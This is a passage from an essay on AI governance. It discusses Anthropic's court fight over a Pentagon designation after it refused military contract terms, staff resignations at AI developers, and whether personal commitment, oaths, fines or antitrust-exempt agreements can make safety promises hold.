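The second law, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority in Washington as holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it trains each new version. The judges reasoned that the military could not use an old version forever. They found no retaliation, because in their view Hegseth excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

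The timing partly supports both courts. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied it to the contract. But newspapers had already reported the dispute, and a contract disagreement cannot explain measures that reached far beyond the Pentagon.

The majority's reading of the 2018 law is worrying for other developers. They all train their own models, so a defence secretary could apparently designate any of them for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. The government can now use this law to penalise a company for insisting on more precautions than officials want, whereas regulators usually penalise companies for taking too few.

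The 2018 designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

### What the refusal cost and what rivals accepted

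The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that it could lose 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. In the evidence before Lin, the billions were a forecast of losses if all the measures stood, although Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes them as already lost. The refusal was expensive, but much less so than the company had feared. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, and Anthropic had a very large stock market listing that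 November.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but kept the company's safety guardrails. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". OpenAI could reply that a supplier inside the Pentagon can at least build some limits into its models, while Anthropic's limits no longer apply to anything the Pentagon does. Outsiders would need to know how the guardrails work in classified systems to judge who is right. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

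Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by 10 September. He added that military users of Palantir's Maven software liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael had an interest in saying that the switch was going well, but it clearly happened. Anthropic's refusal, like Google's eight years earlier, kept the company out of work it objected to but did not stop that work.

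Without Anthropic's refusal, the public would probably have learned much less about what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do with AI, and no court would have examined how far the Pentagon can go in punishing a supplier that refuses.

In the month it refused Hegseth, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development, mainly because of competition, so the refusal does not show that it keeps all its promises. Yet it kept the military limits even though competitors were ready to take the contracts. Its leaders may have cared more about those limits. The limits were also easier to keep, since the company could lose the Pentagon as a customer and still build the best models, while a long pause would have threatened its place at the frontier.

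### Leaving, speaking out and staying

Individual employees face the same choice on a smaller scale. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to the danger. By early October David Robinson had also left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

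Resigning can make a warning more believable because the person gives up money and influence to deliver it. Robinson's criticism is especially credible because he had worked on the documents that tell the public how safe OpenAI's models are. But neither company has announced a change that it attributes to these departures. Regulators were already investigating both companies over the summer's break-ins, so it is hard to tell what the resignations added.

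An earlier resignation had a clearer result. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. When journalists reported on these agreements the next month, OpenAI stopped using them and released former employees from theirs. Kokotajlo had objected to a specific practice that OpenAI could not easily defend and could end without much disruption. A general warning about extinction is far more important, but a company can agree that the risk is serious without changing what it does.

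Employees' influence also depends on how many of them act together and when. Suppose six of the twenty people who test a company's models for dangerous abilities decide that the tests have become too hasty. If they leave one by one over a year, the company can replace them with people who are less worried. But if all six say in the week before a release that they will not sign the test report, the company has to delay the release or explain why it went ahead. Google gave way more because of 4,000 signatures than because of a dozen resignations. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave together, without having to do so.

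Employees have good reasons to stay. OpenAI's old board learned about Altman's conduct from senior staff who still worked there. Someone inside the company also has to build the monitoring that OpenAI's tests lacked in July, and insist on using it. Employees can speak publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, has put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. If everyone with such views followed Bengio's advice, the companies would probably keep building the same models with fewer people to object.

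But employees can nearly always excuse staying by telling themselves that they will be more useful at the next decision than they were at the last. They also own shares that grow more valuable as the company expands, and their reputation may help the company recruit and reassure regulators. Those who stay for safety reasons could write down in advance what would make them leave, such as a release that skips a promised test, and show it to a few colleagues. They would then find it harder to lower their standards without noticing. Those who leave can achieve more by describing particular decisions, as far as confidentiality allows, but California's law protects only some of the employees who might want to do so.

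### How long an unenforced promise lasts

Google's promise on weapons lasted six years and eight months, and Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two years and five months. Anthropic's military limits are about two years old. These figures are a poor measure of how firmly each company held its principles, because Google's promise was easy to keep for most of that time. It kept Google out of some contracts, but the company's main business was growing quickly and its staff would have punished a reversal. Anthropic kept its military limits despite an early threat to billions of dollars of revenue.

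Anthropic's restrictions on military use may be harder to keep in future. It objects to autonomous weapons because Claude is not yet reliable enough, and that reason will weaken as the models improve. If Anthropic later allowed such weapons, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was applying its principle honestly or retreating from it. Anthropic could help by publishing now what evidence of reliability it would require and who would check it.

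The limit on surveillance does not depend on how good the models are, and Congress could write it into law. The law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and it would still apply if Anthropic changed its mind. It would also address the government's main objection, because elected officials would have made the decision.

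## The argument that rules need a commitment beyond the firm

Google's promise on weapons and Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits suggest that the convictions of the people in charge matter more than any formal check. The argument has three steps:

1. A mechanism binds a company only while the people who could change or ignore it choose not to.
2. Those people belong to the company or depend on it.
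3. So a mechanism binds only if those people serve something that they would put ahead of the company's interest, such as a profession, a faith or a duty to humanity.

If this is right, much of the effort that goes into charters, trusts and safety laws would be better spent on choosing who gets the jobs.

### Practices, professions and covenants

*After Virtue* (1981), by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, contains a well-known version of the idea behind the third step. MacIntyre distinguished a practice, such as chess, medicine or architecture, from the institutions that house it. A practice has its own standards of excellence, and some of its rewards come only from doing it well. Institutions are concerned with money, power and status. In MacIntyre's example, an adult gives a child sweets for playing chess and more sweets for winning. A child who wants only the sweets has every reason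 to cheat if they can get away with it, but once the child wants to play well, cheating defeats the purpose. MacIntyre thought practices could not survive without institutions, but that institutions would corrupt them unless the people involved were just, brave and truthful.

Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities could be a practice in this sense. A tester who wants to know what the model can do will keep testing even after the company has enough results for a favourable report.

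The Challenger disaster shows what such a commitment can achieve and where it fails. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in very cold weather because rubber seals in the boosters might not close. NASA objected. A senior Thiokol manager then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and the shuttle broke up the next day, killing all seven people on board. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch recommendation, so a colleague in Utah signed it. McDonald later told the presidential commission that the engineers had opposed the launch. His commitment helped the public find out what had happened, but it could not stop the launch because the company could have someone else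 sign. California's AI law likewise does not require any particular tester to sign off on a model.

Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, described a commitment of this kind in religious terms. In *Faith and Fate* (Sacks, 2008), a speech to Anglican bishops, he argued that governments get people to act by forcing them and markets by paying them, and that societies also need a third way, which he called covenant. Parties to a covenant pledge loyalty to one another instead of each pursuing their own advantage, as parties to a contract do. Sacks writes in *Covenants Transform* that such commitments last "even when they call for sacrifice". An executive who treats a safety promise as a covenant is supposed to keep it even when the gain from breaking it exceeds the penalty, which would be a reason to break it if it were a contract.

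Sacks distinguished a covenant of faith, among people with the same ideals, from a covenant of fate, among people who face the same danger. He did not think that everyone had to share a religion. Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe could be loyal to each other and to the public because they all face that danger, whatever else they believe.

### Rules that are costly to reverse

The first step of the argument is true, but people can have selfish reasons for leaving a rule alone. Drivers keep to their side of the road because they would crash if they didn't, whether or not they feel any commitment to the highway code. The third step therefore doesn't follow from the first two unless the people who could change a rule would gain by doing so.

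James Madison built much of his defence of the US constitution on this point. In Federalist 48 (1788), he doubted that "parchment barriers" (written limits on power) would restrain a legislature. In Federalist 51, he argued for giving the members of each branch of government the means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator need not be a good person to block a president, because doing so also defends the Senate's power.

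By this standard, OpenAI's nonprofit was poorly designed when it shared nearly all its directors with the company, because those directors had no separate position to defend. Madison would presumably have wanted overseers whose reputations improve when they find a problem.

But at Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788, Madison called it "chimerical" to suppose that any form of government could secure liberty without virtue in the people. He expected voters to have enough virtue to choose decent representatives. So he is at most a partial opponent of the argument from commitment.

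The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the case without appealing to virtue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings had often failed to repay loans on time, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payment on much of the crown's debt. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and the government's lenders were well represented there. He also knew that Parliament had just replaced a king. Lenders did not have to believe that William III was more honest than Charles, because he had much more to lose by breaking a promise. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that rates stayed high and unstable for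 decades after the revolution, so the new institutions took longer to convince lenders than North and Weingast's account suggests.

Economists call a promise like this a credible commitment, and AI developers have made a few. Meta cannot take back the money it put into its Oversight Board's trust, and Mark Zuckerberg risks personal penalties if he falsely certifies that Meta is following its privacy programme. The second example also shows that people within a company can have different interests from the company itself. An executive who might go to prison has a good reason to obey the rule even if the firm would profit from breaking it.

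The English case worked because the people a default would hurt could punish the king. The people a dangerous AI model would hurt mostly have no such power over its developer. Its customers and investors have more power, but they often benefit from a quick release. A company can therefore usually weaken a safety promise with little consequence unless a government penalizes it for doing so. Several companies weakened their promises when they revised their safety frameworks.

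### Officials outside the company

Governments are the main problem for the argument's second step. The European Commission's officials, California's attorney general and the judges who hear their cases do not work for OpenAI or Anthropic, and they can do their jobs without loving humanity. An elected attorney general can win votes by suing an unpopular company, which is the kind of motive Madison wanted to use.

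Lobbying restores part of the second step, as the fate of California's and New York's AI bills suggests. Officials also rely on developers for information about the models and, in the Pentagon's case, for the models themselves. But if an official "depends on" a company whenever he or she might want its help or a campaign donation, the step covers nearly everyone in government and explains very little. A more useful question is what a particular official would lose by acting against the company. A state attorney general may lose very little, while a defence official who has built a targeting system on the company's model could lose a great deal.

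On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the most urgent need is for institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He was speaking at a Vatican meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reported that he asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can challenge decisions and get a remedy for harm.

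In his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Pope called for robust regulation, but he also asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit. In the October speech he opposed giving AI systems legal personhood because this could leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He wants a human being to answer for what a machine does, which is close to what Bovens means by accountability.

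The claim that the principles are known is true only at a general level. Most developers would agree with *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026) that a reliable system is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control. They disagree about how much evidence of reliability is enough and how long a company should wait for it. An international institution would have to settle such questions before it could enforce the answers.

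### Whether fines weaken moral motives

Making a promise enforceable could also backfire. Economists and psychologists call it "crowding out" when a fine, payment or formal rule weakens the moral motive for the conduct it applies to. The classic evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel.

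The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals at those six centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but late arrivals stayed at the higher level. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt they were imposing on a teacher who had to stay behind. Once there was a fine, they could treat the extra time as a service with a price, and they kept doing so when the price fell to zero.

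A developer might treat California's fines the same way. Suppose its safety team objects to a release that would cut short a test the company had promised. Before the law passed, the team could argue that the company had given its word. Now someone from finance can reply that the fine would cost less than the delay. If Congress later overrode the state law, the company might not go back to treating the promise as a matter of honour.

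Nobody has shown that this happens at AI companies, and there are good reasons to doubt that the day-care result carries over. The fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels, and parents might have hurried if it had been fifty times higher. The parents also knew the teacher, whereas a large company may have had little moral motive for a fine to weaken. And a law can strengthen the position of employees who do have such a motive, because in most meetings it is more persuasive to object that a plan is illegal than that it breaks a company promise.

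The experiment is a stronger argument against small fines than against enforcement in general, because a company can't simply pay to break a rule if the regulator can order it to withdraw a model.

### What happens when people take an oath

An oath is a deliberate attempt to create a commitment. Doctors have taken oaths for centuries, and a few business schools and banks have copied the practice. IESE's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) notes that earlier studies of whether oaths work had mixed results.

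The largest test is by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. Forty-four researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths. Then 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they earned money, reported their income and paid tax on it, and could keep more by lying. Some took one of the oaths first, and a control group took none. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best cut evasion nearly in half. The other eleven made no statistically significant difference. Neither experts nor ordinary people could reliably predict which oaths would work best, though the experts did somewhat better.

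These are large effects for a few sentences that cost nothing, and a company that wanted its testers to take an oath would be wise to try several wordings. But the participants took the oath just before the game, the stakes were small, and everyone could tell what an honest answer was. An executive would have to remember an oath years later, with billions of dollars at stake, when it might be far from clear what the oath required.

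The Dutch bankers' oath is closer to that situation. In 2013, after the financial crisis, the Netherlands began requiring bank executives and supervisory board members to swear or affirm that they would act with integrity and balance the interests of everyone involved in the bank. It extended the requirement to other bank employees in 2015. In 2016 researchers found that two-thirds of the financial staff who had taken the oath did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, replied that people who broke the oath could face disciplinary proceedings and lose their careers in finance.

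In *The Banker's oath and financial advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2023) tested whether the oath changed what bankers did. They had professional auditors present 201 Dutch financial advisers with a conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's. When the auditor referred directly to the oath, advisers were less likely to put the bank first. The effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted.

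The law required all these advisers to take the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of being reminded of it, not of taking it. The reminder may have made advisers think about their duty, fear for their careers, or both. A customer who mentions the oath probably knows that there is a disciplinary body to complain to, and that body can fine bankers and ban them from the industry. A similar oath at an AI company would be harder to enforce, because AI researchers have no licence to lose and no professional body that can discipline them.

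A workplace can also make people less honest. Economists at the University of Zurich asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss coins and report the results, with up to $200 for those who reported the most profitable tosses. The half who were first asked about their jobs cheated more, according to City AM's *Are bankers dishonest?* People from other industries did not cheat more when reminded of their jobs, as Swissinfo's *Banking industry ‘promotes dishonest behaviour’* reported, and one of the economists, Alain Cohn, recommended a professional oath for bankers. In 2019 Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment at banks in other countries and did not find the same effect, so it may depend on the culture of a particular bank. If so, a researcher who joins an AI developer strongly committed to public safety may become less committed after several years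 among colleagues who talk mostly about beating a competitor.

### The trouble with relying on devoted people

Outsiders cannot observe whether someone is sincere. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he wanted to make money to give away for humanity's benefit. FTX collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers about $8 billion, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In messages to a Vox journalist after the collapse, he agreed that his talk of ethics had largely been a front, though he later played this down. People who had known him for years still disagree about how sincere he was.

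Sacrifice is better evidence of what someone cares about than talk. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, and few people would do that for show. But a sacrifice shows what someone cared about at the time, and the same person may act differently after five more years and a much larger offer. An ambitious leader might also accept a small loss early on to earn the trust of staff and regulators.

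Sincere people can also disagree about what their commitment requires. In November 2023 both OpenAI's directors and the staff who opposed them appealed to the company's mission. Yoshua Bengio thinks people who care about safety should leave the leading developers, while others stay for the same reason. The JC's *The unresolved contradiction at the heart of Rabbi Sacks’s political thought* (2025) raises a similar problem with Sacks's idea of a society built on covenant, arguing that it leaves significant questions about pluralism unanswered. People with different values may not agree on which covenant they have made.

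A profession handles this better than a general duty to humanity does because its rules are narrower. A structural engineer who refuses to certify a bridge needs only a calculation showing that the bridge is too weak, not a theory of what is best for the world. AI safety has few tests this clear, but developers could still agree on some professional rules now, such as that nobody signs a test report they have not had time to check.

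A leader who is sincere and right about the mission can still be dangerous, because people who believe they serve humanity may see a vote against them as an obstacle to the mission. Bovens counts conscience and God as possible accountability forums, but nobody else can observe how either questions or judges the leader. Fried and Reiter's warning about directors who answer to nobody applies to such a leader too. The argument from commitment therefore still requires a rule for removing the committed leader and someone with the power to use it.

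### Competition and the lawsuit over slowing down

Suppose two developers have models of about equal ability, and each needs another three months of tests. If one waits alone, it loses customers, and the public still faces the risk from the other's model. A leader who cares only about profit will release in either case, while one who cares about the public would gladly wait if the other company did, but may decide that waiting alone achieves too little to justify the loss. Even if both leaders care about the public, both companies could still release too early, because neither can be sure the other will wait. They would need an agreement, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

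In the United States such an agreement may be illegal. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would if they were competing.

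*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' complaint that the four companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but a company that does so puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. They cite a statement from July 2026 in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The plaintiffs use the statement as evidence that coordination began early, but it is also evidence that individual restraint was not working.

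The plaintiffs may well lose. They have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar conduct by competitors is not enough. Four chief executives praised the same idea in public, but that does not clearly show that they agreed to do anything. The court hearing the case does not appear to have ruled by early December.

A good motive would probably not protect a real agreement from antitrust law, however. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down, as a restraint of trade, a rule in the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. The engineers were doing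 roughly what the argument from commitment recommends, putting a professional duty to the public ahead of their employers' wish to win contracts.

There is a sensible reason for this. Companies that want to avoid competing can always claim to be protecting somebody, and judges are no better than the public at discerning their motives. An agreement among the four largest developers might also hold back smaller ones or keep prices high. An exemption for safety would need limits. For example, it could cover only discussions about tests and delays, and require a government official to be present and a record to be published.

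Amodei's essay similarly asked the government to mediate discussions between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before they began. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress for an exemption or for regulation. A company can press for a rule that binds everyone without losing ground to its rivals, so leaders committed to safety can make a difference this way even when they feel unable to slow down alone. In September, though, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.
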